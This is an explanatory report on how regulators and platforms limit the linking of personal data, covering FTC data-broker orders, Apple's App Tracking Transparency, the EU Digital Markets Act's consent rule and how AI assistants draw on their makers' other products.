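Deleting location records doesn't delete what a company has already learned from them. If a broker puts Nora on a list of probable neurology patients and then erases her trail, she stays on the list. The X-Mode order therefore requires the company to destroy its "data products" too. These include any model, algorithm or derived data developed "in whole or part" from locations collected without express consent. The order names audience segments as an example. X-Mode had 90 days to destroy them all and confirm this to the FTC.

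Mobilewalla had 120 days to delete its data products, but could keep them if within 90 days it obtained records of consent, de-identified the underlying locations, or made them non-sensitive. This weakens the remedy, because a model may retain information from the original data even after the company has de-identified its stored copy. The Kochava order doesn't mention data products, so Kochava could de-identify its old records and keep a model built from them.

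This could be the most expensive term in the orders for an AI developer. The definition in the X-Mode order sets no minimum share of unlawfully collected data, so a developer could have to destroy a whole language model because of one such dataset among thousands. The five companies dealt mainly in location data and audience segments, which are much cheaper to rebuild. It is uncertain whether the FTC would seek the same remedy against a large general-purpose model.

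A private lawsuit led to some of the limits on use that the FTC's Kochava order lacks. The law firm Proskauer (2026) describes a class settlement, approved in November 2025, that restricts Kochava's use of data for machine learning. Under the settlement, only an app's developer may use the data that Kochava's SDK collects from that app, and Kochava must delete older SDK data that it kept for its own benefit. An SDK company that can use each app's data only for that app's developer can't combine data across apps to build profiles for itself. The people affected kept their right to seek damages.

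### States that go further

Some states now restrict the sale of any precise location, so no one has to decide which places are sensitive. In *A view from DC* in May 2026, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that Maryland, Oregon and Virginia ban such sales and that he expected Connecticut to join them. Connecticut's governor signed its bill, SB 4, on May 27. Under such a ban, a broker couldn't sell Nora's trail even with the hospital removed. The ban wouldn't affect a developer that linked the trail to her conversations inside one company, because the developer would have sold nothing.

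Data minimisation rules can apply when a company links data internally, because they limit what it may collect or do with data even if the data never leaves the company. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act took effect in October 2025 and has applied to companies' handling of data since April 2026. It allows a company to collect, process or share sensitive data only where strictly necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service the person requested. Sensitive data includes precise location and data that a company uses to identify someone's health condition.

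The Maryland rule resembles the exception in the Kochava order, but it covers a company's own processing, not just disclosure. A chatbot company in Maryland could use Nora's hospital visits to answer her question about appointments, but it would struggle to show that using them to choose advertisements was strictly necessary. Personalisation is again the hard case, because the company could describe a personalised assistant as the product she requested. California's rule is looser, but its test of what people reasonably expect also covers internal use.

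On August 1, 2026, data brokers had to begin acting on the requests collected through California's deletion system. They must retrieve new requests at least every 45 days and delete the matching records. Connecticut's new law requires a similar system by July 2028, and brokers will get access to it that October. Both systems apply to brokers, so they don't cover a developer's records of its own users. If Nora lived in California, she could use the system to remove her location trail from brokers' records, but she would have to ask the chatbot company itself to delete her question about Parkinson's disease.

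## Did permission prompts reduce tracking across apps?

The FTC's orders bind five companies. Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT), introduced in April 2021, requires every iPhone and iPad app to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' products. The prompt worked in one respect, because apps can't read the device's advertising ID if the user refuses. But developers kept most of the tracking SDKs in their apps, and companies with plenty of their own data were affected least.

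### What a refusal blocks and what it only forbids

Apple defines tracking as linking data from an app with "user or device data collected from other companies' apps, websites, or offline properties" to target or measure advertising, as quoted in *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022). Sharing data with a data broker also counts. Before an app does either or reads the advertising ID, it must show a standard window where the user can allow or refuse tracking.

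Suppose Nora has an iPhone and denies her weather app permission to track her. Her phone then gives the app a row of zeros instead of her advertising ID. Apple's rules also forbid the app to track her by other means, but the phone doesn't enforce this. In a training session for developers, Apple explained that matching users by email address requires permission even if the company hashes the address first. Developers are also responsible for the SDKs in their apps. If an SDK links users' data with other companies' data for advertising, Apple requires the developer to ask permission, even if the developer receives only aggregate statistics from the SDK.

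| What the weather company does after Nora refuses | Does iOS block it? | Does Apple's tracking rule forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads her advertising ID | Yes | Yes |
| Sends her hashed email address to an advertising network, which matches it to her purchases | No | Yes |
| Recognises her phone by its model, language and settings | No | Yes |
| Sells her location to a data broker | No | Yes |
| Targets advertisements using data from another app it owns | No | No |
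| Joins her location to an unrelated company's data to train an AI model | No | No |

The company may link data from its own apps because the definition mentions only other companies' data. Kollnig and colleagues object that the distinction between a company's own data and other companies' data is rarely the root of a privacy problem. They prefer W3C's approach, which depends on whether data moves between contexts. The AI example falls outside the rule because its purpose isn't advertising.

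### What changed inside the apps

Estimates of how many people agree to tracking vary widely. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) gives a range of 11% to 15% soon after the launch and an industry average of 38% in early 2026. Apple told the French competition authority that the average was between 50% and 60%, according to the authority's *Decision 25-D-02 of 31 March 2025* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2025). Some of these figures may count only people who saw the prompt and others all iPhone users, which would explain part of the gap. The French authority noted that even Apple's figure was well below the share who agreed in the consent windows that apps show to comply with data protection law.

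Kollnig and colleagues studied what the new rules changed by comparing two versions of each app from the UK App Store, one from before iOS 14 and one that the developer had updated by October 2021. They began with 1,759 pairs and could test 1,685. They searched each version's code for tracking SDKs, then ran it for 30 seconds without touching the screen and recorded what it sent. The phone with the older versions was set to allow tracking, and the phone with the newer versions was set to refuse it.

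| | Older versions, tracking allowed | Newer versions, tracking refused |
|---|---|---|
| Apps with at least one tracking SDK | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Average number of tracking SDKs | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average number of tracking domains contacted | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the advertising ID | 26.0% | 0% |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |

The fall from 26% to zero shows that refusing permission reliably withholds the ID, but not how far tracking fell among real users, some of whom agree to it. Some of the rise in tracking domains came from apps contacting new addresses after Google reorganised its analytics services, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean more tracking.

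Many developers never asked users for permission to track them. Half of the newer app versions contained the Apple code needed to read the advertising ID, but only 24.7% declared that they might request permission. The others with that code could not read the ID on newer phones, though some may never have used it.

The study covers only apps that developers kept in the store and updated within a few months of the change. Its 30-second test also misses anything that happens after a person logs in or starts using the app. The study is therefore good evidence about the advertising ID but weaker evidence about other things a company might do with an app's data.

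### How companies could keep tracking

One substitute for the advertising ID is fingerprinting, recognising a phone by a combination of details such as its model, language and software version. Kollnig and colleagues found nine apps doing something similar with code from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The code sent details of the phone to Umeng's server, which returned an identifier that was the same in different apps, a practice Apple forbids. The researchers told Apple in November 2021. When they checked again in February 2022, some of the apps were still fetching the identifier and others had started encrypting the exchange. In a small test on a newer version of iOS, they didn't see any apps doing this.

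Far more apps than those nine sent details that could be used for fingerprinting, and a company can do the matching on its own server, where Apple can't see it. Those details also have ordinary uses, such as fixing crashes, so collecting them doesn't prove that companies use them to identify people. There is more direct evidence that at least one company looked for substitutes for the advertising ID. Ogury, an advertising company, told the French authority that it could read the ID of only 30% of Apple users and had been forced to develop other identification techniques, which it described as compatible with Apple's rules.

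Email addresses and logins link a person's activity across apps more reliably than fingerprints do. If Nora signs in to both the weather app and the shop with user@example.com, the hashes of her address match whether or not she allowed tracking. Kollnig and colleagues point out that large tracking companies can use such logins, along with internet addresses, to connect the separate identifiers they assign in each app, but didn't measure how often this happens.

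A login can be useful for tracking even without an advertising ID. In 2025, researchers found that when someone opened a website containing Meta's or Yandex's tracking code in an Android phone's browser, the code passed an identifier to that company's app on the same phone. The company could then link the visit to a logged-in account or to the device. Clearing cookies didn't reliably prevent this. Meta stopped after the researchers published their findings. Android has no equivalent of Apple's ATT prompt, so the method didn't bypass one, but withholding the advertising ID would not have stopped Meta from matching a visit to an account.

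Other companies turned to Apple's measurement system, SKAdNetwork, which tells advertisers how well a campaign worked without identifying individual users. Kollnig and colleagues found its code in 78.4% of the older app versions and 81.8% of the newer ones. This is the kind of substitution Apple wanted, but it made advertisers more dependent on Apple. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising campaigns, complained to the French authority that app developers now had to go through Apple for information they used to get from independent firms.

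### Who lost money

Several advertising companies gave the French authority data on their iPhone business before and after the prompt. Criteo placed 61% fewer advertisements in iPhone apps in August 2021 than in February, but 5% more in Android apps. Adikteev, which shows people advertisements for apps they have already used, said its iPhone sales fell by 67% while its Android sales grew by 47%. At the exchange OpenX, spending on advertisements shown on Apple devices halved between the second and third quarters of 2021.

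These companies had a reason to stress their losses. Comparing iPhones with Android also exaggerates the damage, because some advertisers moved their spending from iPhones to Android, which lowered revenue on iPhones and raised it on Android. Admax, which sells advertising space for app publishers, saw this happen, but said the extra Android revenue didn't make up for what its customers lost on iPhones.

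Large companies were hurt too. Kollnig and colleagues cite a Financial Times estimate that the change would cost leading technology companies about $10 billion, though the newspaper later reported the effect was smaller than the companies had feared. According to heise online's *Reject app tracking*, Facebook complained of billions in losses but eventually managed to change its advertising system. Pinterest warned investors that advertisers might move to bigger platforms such as Facebook and Google, which could measure results better. A company that already knows a lot about its users from its own products needs other companies' data less.

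If the prompt had made free apps unprofitable, more developers should have started charging for them. PPC Land describes a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler that tested this by comparing Apple's store with Google's, which had no such prompt. The prompt raised the likelihood that an app charged an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, or about seven apps in every 10,000. This suggests that developers largely kept their apps free, though they may have earned less from them.

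### Did Apple's rule favour Apple?

Apple sells advertising in its App Store and uses data from its own products to target it. It doesn't need the advertising ID for this or combine its data with other companies' data, so under its own definition it isn't tracking anyone. In February 2025, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), Germany's competition authority, made three preliminary objections:

- The definition leaves out Apple's practice of combining data from the App Store, Apple accounts and connected devices.
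- Other companies' apps may have to show up to four consent windows in a row, compared with at most two in Apple's apps.
- Apple worded its own window to encourage agreement and the window for other apps to encourage refusal.

France's Autorité de la concurrence fined Apple €150 million the following month. It accepted that Apple may protect privacy more strictly than the law does, but found the way Apple had done so neither necessary nor proportionate. Permission given through Apple's prompt wasn't valid consent under data protection law, so publishers had to ask again in their own window. Users needed to refuse tracking only once but had to agree to it twice. *Targeted advertising*, the authority's announcement of the fine, adds that Apple hadn't asked for any consent in its own apps until iOS 15, and afterwards asked only once. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, advised that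 small changes would let Apple's prompt also obtain valid consent for publishers without weakening users' protection.

Apple argued that any effect on publishers came from consumers' choices rather than the prompt, and that the advertising industry had adapted and was growing strongly. The authority blamed the prompt's design. Apple's appeal is pending. Italy's competition authority imposed a similar fine of €98.6 million in December 2025.

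Germany and Poland accepted changes to the prompt. The German settlement of August 2026 involved no fine and no finding that Apple broke the law. It requires Apple to remove the word "tracking" and a warning hand symbol. Publishers may use up to 4,000 characters, instead of a sentence or two, to explain why they want the data. They can also merge Apple's prompt with their own consent window, so that one answer counts for both. If they keep the two separate, one option lets them show Apple's prompt again after 12 months to people who agreed in the publisher's window but refused in Apple's. Apple must also make the prompt for its own advertising more accurate and more like the one publishers show. Poland's decision of October 2026 requires neutral notices and, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026), an independent officer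 to handle publishers' complaints.

Apple has consistently denied favouring itself. *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit* (Tsai, 2026) describes a £2 billion lawsuit in London on behalf of app developers. In response to the lawsuit, Apple told Reuters in September 2026 that it was "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers". MacRumors' *Apple Faces Polish Antitrust Probe Over App Tracking Transparency* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Apple blamed the "data tracking industry" for opposing the prompt and warned that pressure might force it to withdraw the feature in Europe. Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that when Apple settled in Germany, it said that it still considered the existing prompt clear and effective, and that German data protection authorities agreed.

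Apple is right that the same definition applies to everyone, but exempting a company's own data benefits Apple far more than the maker of a weather app. That doesn't make the prompt bad for privacy, and PPC Land reports that the German data protection authorities welcomed it. They didn't consider it legally necessary, but supported it partly because some publishers don't fully comply with the law.

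Competition law required Apple to treat other companies more as it treats itself, but didn't require anyone to link less data. Under the German settlement, Apple can still combine data across its own services without showing the ATT prompt. Users may find the revised prompt harder to follow. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects longer and more complicated requests. Nobody yet knows whether more people will agree to tracking. Belfiore (2026), in *En Europe, Apple sera un peu moins alarmiste sur ces apps*, reports that the revised prompt will arrive with iOS 27.2 and be mandatory in five European countries.

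### Permission to share data with an AI company

In November 2025, Apple added AI to its app review rules. Rule 5.1.2(i) now requires developers to disclose where they will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI, and obtain explicit permission before doing so". The rule already required consent for sharing personal data, but according to Storyboard18's *Apple tightens App review rules on AI data sharing* (2025), this was the first time Apple had named AI companies in its privacy rules. Developers can therefore no longer easily argue that sending a user's words to an outside model is just a technical step.

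The AI rule is broader than ATT because it isn't limited to advertising. It covers, for example, an app that sends a diary entry to another company's model for a summary. But developers design their own permission request, and iOS withholds nothing if the user refuses. iGeeksBlog's *Apple’s New App Review Guidelines Tighten Rules on Apps Sharing Personal Data* noted at the time that it was unclear which kinds of AI the rule covered and how strictly Apple would enforce it.

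Apple has enforced the rule at least once. In *iOS App Review*, an undated thread on Apple's developer forum, the maker of an app called Tenkobo says that Apple repeatedly rejected it for sending personal data to Google's Gemini without a clear explanation and permission. The rejection notice lists four requirements:

1. Disclose what data the app will send.
2. Specify who will receive it.
3. Get the user's permission before sending it.
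4. Describe the app's data collection and uses in the privacy policy, and confirm that any third party gives the data the same or equal protection.

The developer says that the app already did what Apple asked and that Apple wouldn't say what was missing. The case is a single dispute told from one side. It shows that reviewers check for the disclosure, but no one has measured how many apps now ask, how many people refuse, or whether less data reaches AI companies. Reviewers can check a permission screen more easily than they can check what a developer's server passes on, and developers often describe their own data practices incorrectly.

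Google may have introduced a similar rule for Android in July 2026, according to *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*, a guide from the software testing company QAwerk.

Suppose Nora's weather app adds a chat feature that runs on the chatbot company's model. The weather company must tell her that her questions and location will go to the chatbot company, and she can refuse. If the chatbot company then buys the weather app, her data no longer goes to a third party. Neither of Apple's permission rules would require the merged company to ask before linking her location to her question about Parkinson's disease. The EU's Digital Markets Act, however, requires consent for some such linking by the largest platforms.

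## When may one company combine data from its own products?

In the EU, the largest platforms generally need a person's consent before they link that person's data across their own products. Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes this rule on gatekeepers, the companies that the European Commission has designated because of their size and position. If a gatekeeper with a search engine bought the weather app Nora uses, it couldn't combine her location history with her searches unless she agreed, even though no data would leave the company. Other companies only have to meet the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a legal basis for any use of personal data but accepts several besides consent.

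### The German case against Facebook

The rule grew out of a competition case. Facebook's terms of service let it add data from WhatsApp, Instagram and other companies' websites to a user's Facebook account. The websites sent their data through Facebook code such as the Like button. In February 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from combining the data in this way for users in Germany unless they consented voluntarily. Each service could still collect its own data. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, called the restriction an "internal divestiture" of Facebook's data.

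The authority reasoned that Facebook had over 95% of the daily users of social networks in Germany, so people who disliked its terms had no comparable network to switch to. Their agreement therefore wasn't voluntary, and without valid consent Facebook had no legal basis for combining the data. The authority treated this breach of the GDPR as an abuse of dominance because Facebook's market power had enabled it to impose the terms.

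The most disputed step was treating a privacy breach as an abuse of dominance. A court in Düsseldorf suspended the order in August 2019 because it doubted that the terms harmed competition. It thought people had simply weighed the benefits of a free network against its terms. Germany's Federal Court of Justice lifted the suspension in June 2020. It reasoned that some people might want a more personalised Facebook that drew on their activity elsewhere, while others might want one that used only their activity on Facebook, but the company offered only the first. The DMA later required a choice of this kind.

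The Düsseldorf court then referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21) on July 4, 2023. The Court held that a competition authority may consider whether a dominant company complies with the GDPR, as long as the authority cooperates with data protection regulators and doesn't contradict their decisions. It also examined the legal bases Meta, Facebook's parent company, could use for linking user data.

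Meta argued that it needed the data to perform its contract with users. The Court replied that this justification applies only if the company couldn't provide the main service without the data. It doubted that personalised content met this test. It also doubted that making several Meta services work smoothly together did, since people can use each one separately. Meta's commercial interest in personalised advertising wasn't enough either, because users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to process their data for this purpose without their consent.

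The remaining legal basis was consent, which a dominant company can validly obtain, although its position makes it harder to show that people agreed freely. People must be able to refuse a particular use of their data without giving up the whole service, and the company must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The Court also required separate consent for data from Facebook and data from elsewhere. The Bundeskartellamt closed its case in October 2024, after Meta had given people more control over both kinds of linking.

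### Four practices that need consent

The case had taken more than five years and bound one company. Under the DMA, the Commission designates particular products, such as a search engine, a social network or an operating system, as core platform services, without having to prove that the gatekeeper abused its position or that anyone suffered harm. The gatekeeper then has six months to comply. The first gatekeepers have had to follow Article 5(2) since March 2024, and by April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 core platform services, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied its first review of the law.

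The table applies the four parts of Article 5(2) to an imaginary gatekeeper. Its search engine, phone operating system and advertising network are core platform services, and it also runs a weather app and a chatbot as separate products.

| Article 5(2) | What needs consent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Using data from other companies' sites and apps for advertising, when those sites and apps use the gatekeeper's core service | The shop's website contains the gatekeeper's advertising code, and the gatekeeper uses Nora's cutlery purchase to choose advertisements she sees elsewhere |
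| (b) | Combining data from a core service with data from any other service, including another company's | The gatekeeper puts Nora's searches and her location history from the weather app in one profile |
| (c) | Cross-using data from a core service in a separate service, or the reverse | The chatbot looks up one of Nora's recent searches to answer a question and stores nothing |
| (d) | Signing people in to another service in order to combine their data | Nora's phone logs her in to the chatbot automatically |

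Part (c) covers cases where one service looks up a user's data in another, which a ban on merged databases would miss. The draft *Guidelines on the interplay between the DMA and the GDPR* confirm that even a single use of someone's likes or viewing history in another service can need consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the EU's data protection regulators work together, published the draft with the Commission in October 2025.

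The draft also says that under part (d), a gatekeeper must ask for consent before it signs the person in, not just before it combines the data. Under part (a), Nora would normally consent on the shop's website, because the gatekeeper's code collects her data there. The gatekeeper remains responsible for making sure the shop asked properly, and should receive none of her data if she refuses.

Part (c) has an exception for services that the gatekeeper provides together with, or in support of, each other. For instance, a marketplace can pass a buyer's identity to the gatekeeper's payment service, and a search engine can pass a single query to the gatekeeper's advertising service to show an advertisement next to the results. But the two services must be closely connected, and the gatekeeper may use only the data that is strictly necessary for the connected function and that people would reasonably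 expect it to use. It can't keep the data longer than that function requires.

This exception could matter a great deal for AI. The draft gives no example involving an assistant, and a gatekeeper could argue that the assistant in its search engine or messaging app supports that product. If that argument succeeded, the assistant could use a search Nora had just made to answer her next question. The gatekeeper would find it much harder to argue that the assistant strictly needed a year of her searches. The exception also covers only cross-use, so the gatekeeper would still need consent to combine her searches and conversations in one profile.

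Article 5(2) does not cover data that stays inside a single service. A gatekeeper therefore has a reason to present two products as one, and the Commission's decision about where a core service ends can determine whether the gatekeeper must ask for consent.

### What the company must offer people who refuse

Before using any of the four practices, a gatekeeper must give people a specific choice and get consent that is valid under the GDPR.

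A specific choice means that people who refuse get a less personalised but equivalent version of the service. According to the EDPB draft, this version should match the personalised one in performance, experience and conditions of access. The gatekeeper can remove features or make the service worse only if the loss follows directly from not having the data, and it must explain any such loss when it asks for consent. If Nora refuses to let an assistant use her location history, the assistant may be unable to warn her that a hospital appointment clashes with a shift. But the company couldn't give her slower answers or a lower limit on questions.

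Valid consent requires a separate choice for each purpose. The draft treats personalising content, personalising advertisements and developing services as three purposes, so a single "Agree" button for all three wouldn't be valid. Refusing must be as easy as agreeing, and pre-ticked boxes don't count. If someone refuses, the gatekeeper can't ask again for the same purpose for a year, even in different words. Closing the window doesn't count as refusing, so the gatekeeper may ask again, but it can't use the data in the meantime.

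Article 5(2) also removes two of the six legal bases that the GDPR would otherwise allow:

| Legal basis under the GDPR | Can a gatekeeper use it for the four practices? |
|---|---|
| Consent | Yes, if it also offers the specific choice |
| Performing a contract with the person | No |
| The company's or someone else's legitimate interests | No |
| A legal obligation | Yes, for example if a law requires the company to combine data to detect fraud |
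| Protecting someone's life or other vital interests | Yes, but rarely |
| A task in the public interest | Yes, but rarely |

Contract and legitimate interests are the two legal bases that let a company decide for itself, at least at first, that it may combine data. A gatekeeper can't rely on either, so it can't justify combining Nora's records by arguing that she signed up for a personalised assistant.

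A company that relies on consent to use health data needs explicit consent. EU law defines health data far more broadly than California does. The draft cites Court of Justice rulings that data counts as sensitive if it reveals someone's health indirectly, including through cross-referencing, and even if the conclusion is wrong. Data about Nora's cutlery could therefore be health data once a company combines it with her hospital visits to infer an illness, even if the tremor was her father's. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online services deal with illegal content and other risks, bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, even with their consent.

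The guidelines aren't final. The European Commission's *Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation* (2026) reports that over 100 organisations and individuals responded to the draft, and that the Commission and the EDPB expected to adopt the final text in the last quarter of 2026. Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson giving the same timetable in May. The Commission and the EDPB don't appear to have adopted the text by early December. The final version will only be their interpretation of the law, and the EU courts could read Article 5(2) differently.

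### Meta's choice between consent and payment

Meta relied on the Court's reference to an appropriate fee. From November 2023, Facebook and Instagram users in the EU could either keep using the services for free and let Meta combine their data for personalised advertising, or pay for a version without advertisements, at €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone.

On April 23, 2025, the Commission decided that this breached Article 5(2) and fined Meta €200 million. Users had no option that was equivalent to the free service but used less of their data, and the Commission found that the arrangement didn't let them consent freely. The EDPB draft draws from the decision the general principle that if people who consent get a service for free, people who refuse should in principle get the alternative for free too.

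Meta argued that the Court of Justice had approved subscriptions, and it appealed. The judgment helps Meta only partly, because the Court was interpreting consent under the GDPR and allowed a fee only "if necessary". The DMA separately requires a less personalised equivalent, and a paid service without advertisements is a different product from a free service with less personalised advertisements. The EU courts haven't yet decided whether the Commission's reading is right.

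In November 2024, before the decision, Meta had lowered its prices and added a free version with less personalised advertisements. It changed the offer again after talks with the Commission. According to the European Commission, users have been able to choose since the end of January 2026 between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertisements and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The paid version is still available. In April 2026, the Commission acknowledged the new offer but still planned to collect evidence on how many people used it and what effect it had.

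India's competition authority dealt with a similar ultimatum from Meta. In January 2021, WhatsApp told users they had to accept a new privacy policy, which covered sharing data with other Meta companies, to keep using the app. The Competition Commission of India found in November 2024 that this was an abuse of dominance and fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees, or about $25 million. It also banned WhatsApp from sharing users' data with other Meta companies for advertising for five years, even if users agreed to it. For other purposes, WhatsApp had to explain the sharing and let users opt out.

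In November 2025, an appeal tribunal upheld the fine but removed the five-year ban. It later clarified that users' right to refuse also applies to advertising, and the dispute then went to India's Supreme Court. The ban would have protected even people who accept every prompt. The remaining opt-out protects Indian users less than Article 5(2), which requires an opt-in.

### Has the rule reduced Meta's data advantage?

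Many people refuse when a gatekeeper has to ask before combining their data. The European Commission found that more than 45% of users withhold consent for some gatekeepers, and that the refusal rate reaches 90% in some situations. By comparison, very few Californians have used the state's deletion system, which they have to find for themselves. The Commission doesn't specify which gatekeepers or consent screens its figures describe, and it acknowledges that a screen's design can strongly affect people's answers. The figures also don't measure how much less data the companies combined.

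Consumer groups want the Commission to go further. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, filed a complaint against Meta's consent-or-pay model in November 2023 because it considered the choice unfair and misleading. Some respondents to the Commission's review also asked for stronger action against intimidating consent screens. Meta said the 2025 decision was in effect a multibillion-dollar tariff that forced it to offer an inferior service, and that limits on personalised advertising hurt European businesses. Other companies and trade groups have complained about legal uncertainty and overlap with the GDPR.

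The high refusal rates weaken the claim that users find the less personalised service inferior. Meta's point about businesses has better support. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022), Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues ran an experiment on campaigns that normally used data about purchases on advertisers' own websites. For part of the audience, Meta's system instead used clicks inside Meta's apps to choose who saw the advertisements. Without the outside data, an additional customer cost the typical advertiser roughly a third more, and small advertisers lost the most. The team included Meta researchers. The experiment also concerned data from other companies' websites, so it doesn't show what combining Facebook data with Instagram data is worth.

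The same result suggests that the rule can reduce a real advantage. *Harnessing Platform Envelopment in the Digital World* (Condorelli and Padilla, 2020) explains how such an advantage can spread. A dominant platform enters a second market and requires people to let it combine their data from both. It earns money from the combined data in its original market, so it can offer the new service at a price that a rival with only one product can't match. It could then take over the second market and strengthen its hold on the first. A free AI assistant from an advertising company would fit this pattern. Letting people refuse the combination would make the strategy less profitable.

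There are several reasons to expect the effect on Meta to be modest:

- Facebook and Instagram each hold a great deal of data about their own users, and Meta doesn't need consent under Article 5(2) to use each service's data within that service.
- If 45% of users refuse, Meta may still have combined records for the other 55%.
- Meta can learn patterns from people who agree and apply them to people who don't. If the combined records show that people who watch certain videos on Instagram tend to buy certain products, Meta can use this to target someone who refused but watched the same videos.

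The last problem is an example of what economists call a data externality, where one person's data reveals something about others. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Too Much Data* that people can then share more data than is good for them collectively, because refusing protects each person less once others have agreed.

Article 5(2) at least puts the burden on the companies with the most data of their own, which Apple's tracking prompt largely spared. But rivals gain only a relative advantage, because they don't receive any of the data that a gatekeeper can no longer combine.

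### Which AI assistants does the rule cover?

Five of the seven gatekeepers run well-known AI assistants. The other two are ByteDance, designated for TikTok, and Booking. As of early December 2026, the Commission hadn't designated any AI assistant as a core platform service. Article 5(2) still applies, however, if a gatekeeper links an assistant's data with data from a designated service.

| Company | AI assistant | Gatekeeper | Core platform services whose data the assistant would generally need consent to use |
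|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Gemini | Yes | Search, YouTube, Maps, Android, Chrome |
| Amazon | Alexa | Yes | Amazon's marketplace |
| Apple | Siri | Yes | App Store, Safari, iOS |
| Meta | Meta AI | Yes | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Yes | Windows, LinkedIn |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | No | None |
| Anthropic | Claude | No | None |

The rule also applies when a company uses data from an AI assistant for advertising. Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements in many countries outside the EU. If it did this on Instagram in the EU, Article 5(2) would generally require consent. How the rule applies to training is less clear, because a court in Cologne held in 2025 that putting Facebook and Instagram posts in one training dataset didn't amount to combining them.

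Article 5(2) has a surprising gap for email. The Commission agreed not to designate Gmail or Outlook.com, because email runs on open standards and it didn't consider either service an important gateway between businesses and consumers. If Gemini reads Nora's Gmail to answer a question, Article 5(2) doesn't apply to that link alone, because neither product is a core platform service. It does apply if Gemini also uses her search history. Yet her inbox, with its appointment letters and receipts, could easily reveal more about her than her searches. The Commission based its decision about Gmail on competition between email services, not on how sensitive emails are.

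The European Commission discussed AI at length in its April 2026 review but didn't propose changing the DMA. Many respondents thought strict enforcement of the existing rules would solve most problems. Others wanted a new category for chatbots and AI models, while a smaller group, including gatekeepers, argued that the market was competitive and too young to regulate further. The Commission said it would continue to assess how the consent rule applies to gatekeepers' new AI services. It would also consider whether some assistants fit the law's existing virtual assistant category, or whether to open an investigation into adding a new category. No company had notified it of a virtual assistant that met the size thresholds.

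Gatekeepers are also buying AI companies. They must tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, and the vast majority of those they reported in 2025 concerned AI. Article 5(2) also applies to the data they acquire with these companies if they combine it with data from a core platform service.

OpenAI could become a gatekeeper, but probably not soon. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) considers a gatekeeper designation no longer far-fetched, because the DMA also covers search engines. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, compared with a DMA threshold of 45 million a month, and investors value OpenAI at far more than the required €75 billion. But a service must also have at least 10,000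 business users a year and pass both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years, and ChatGPT's search function only launched in October 2024.

After an investigation, the Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper even if it misses the thresholds. If the company's position isn't yet entrenched but soon will be, the Commission can impose only some of the DMA's duties, and the consent rule in Article 5(2) isn't among them. To apply that rule to OpenAI before it passed the thresholds, the Commission would therefore have to show that OpenAI's position was already entrenched.

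The effect of a designation would also depend on what it covered. If only ChatGPT's search function were designated a core platform service, OpenAI might need consent to use people's searches in their other conversations. If all of ChatGPT were designated, data moving between searches and conversations would stay within one service, and Article 5(2) would apply only when OpenAI linked ChatGPT with another product.

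Anthropic is further from designation. It doesn't run a search engine, social network or operating system, so to designate it, the Commission would probably have to treat Claude as a virtual assistant or wait for a new category.

For both companies, the main limit on linking in the EU is the GDPR as the Court of Justice interpreted it in the Facebook case. If Nora asked ChatGPT to check her calendar, OpenAI could plausibly rely on its contract with her, but it couldn't easily rely on that contract to choose advertisements. Unlike a gatekeeper, it could still argue that its legitimate interests outweighed hers, and it wouldn't have to offer her an equivalent service if she refused, except where it relied on her consent. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, might narrow this difference between gatekeepers and other companies. According to Pliauškaitė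 in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, it covers manipulative design and unfair personalisation, but Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a text.

The Commission's decisions on AI so far have mostly concerned competitors' access. Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026) reports that on July 16, 2026, the Commission ordered Google to open Android's features to other companies' assistants on the same terms as Gemini and to share anonymised search data with rivals. In June it had ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival chatbots during an investigation, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). It issued that order under competition law, not the DMA. These orders give people more assistants to choose from, but they may also let companies outside Article 5(2) see more of what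 people do on their phones.

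## How do AI companies link conversations with their own other products?

Data can move between an assistant and its developer's other products in either direction. By default, Meta uses what people tell its Meta AI assistant to help choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Google's Gemini assistant uses people's emails, photos and searches to help answer their questions, but only if they connect those apps. Since October 2026, Google's privacy policy has also allowed data from connected apps to shape advertisements.

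### From Meta AI to the feed

Meta (2025) announced on October 1, 2025, that it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with Meta AI to choose the content and advertisements it shows them. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. Meta began notifying users on October 7, and the change took effect on December 16. More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month at the time of the announcement.

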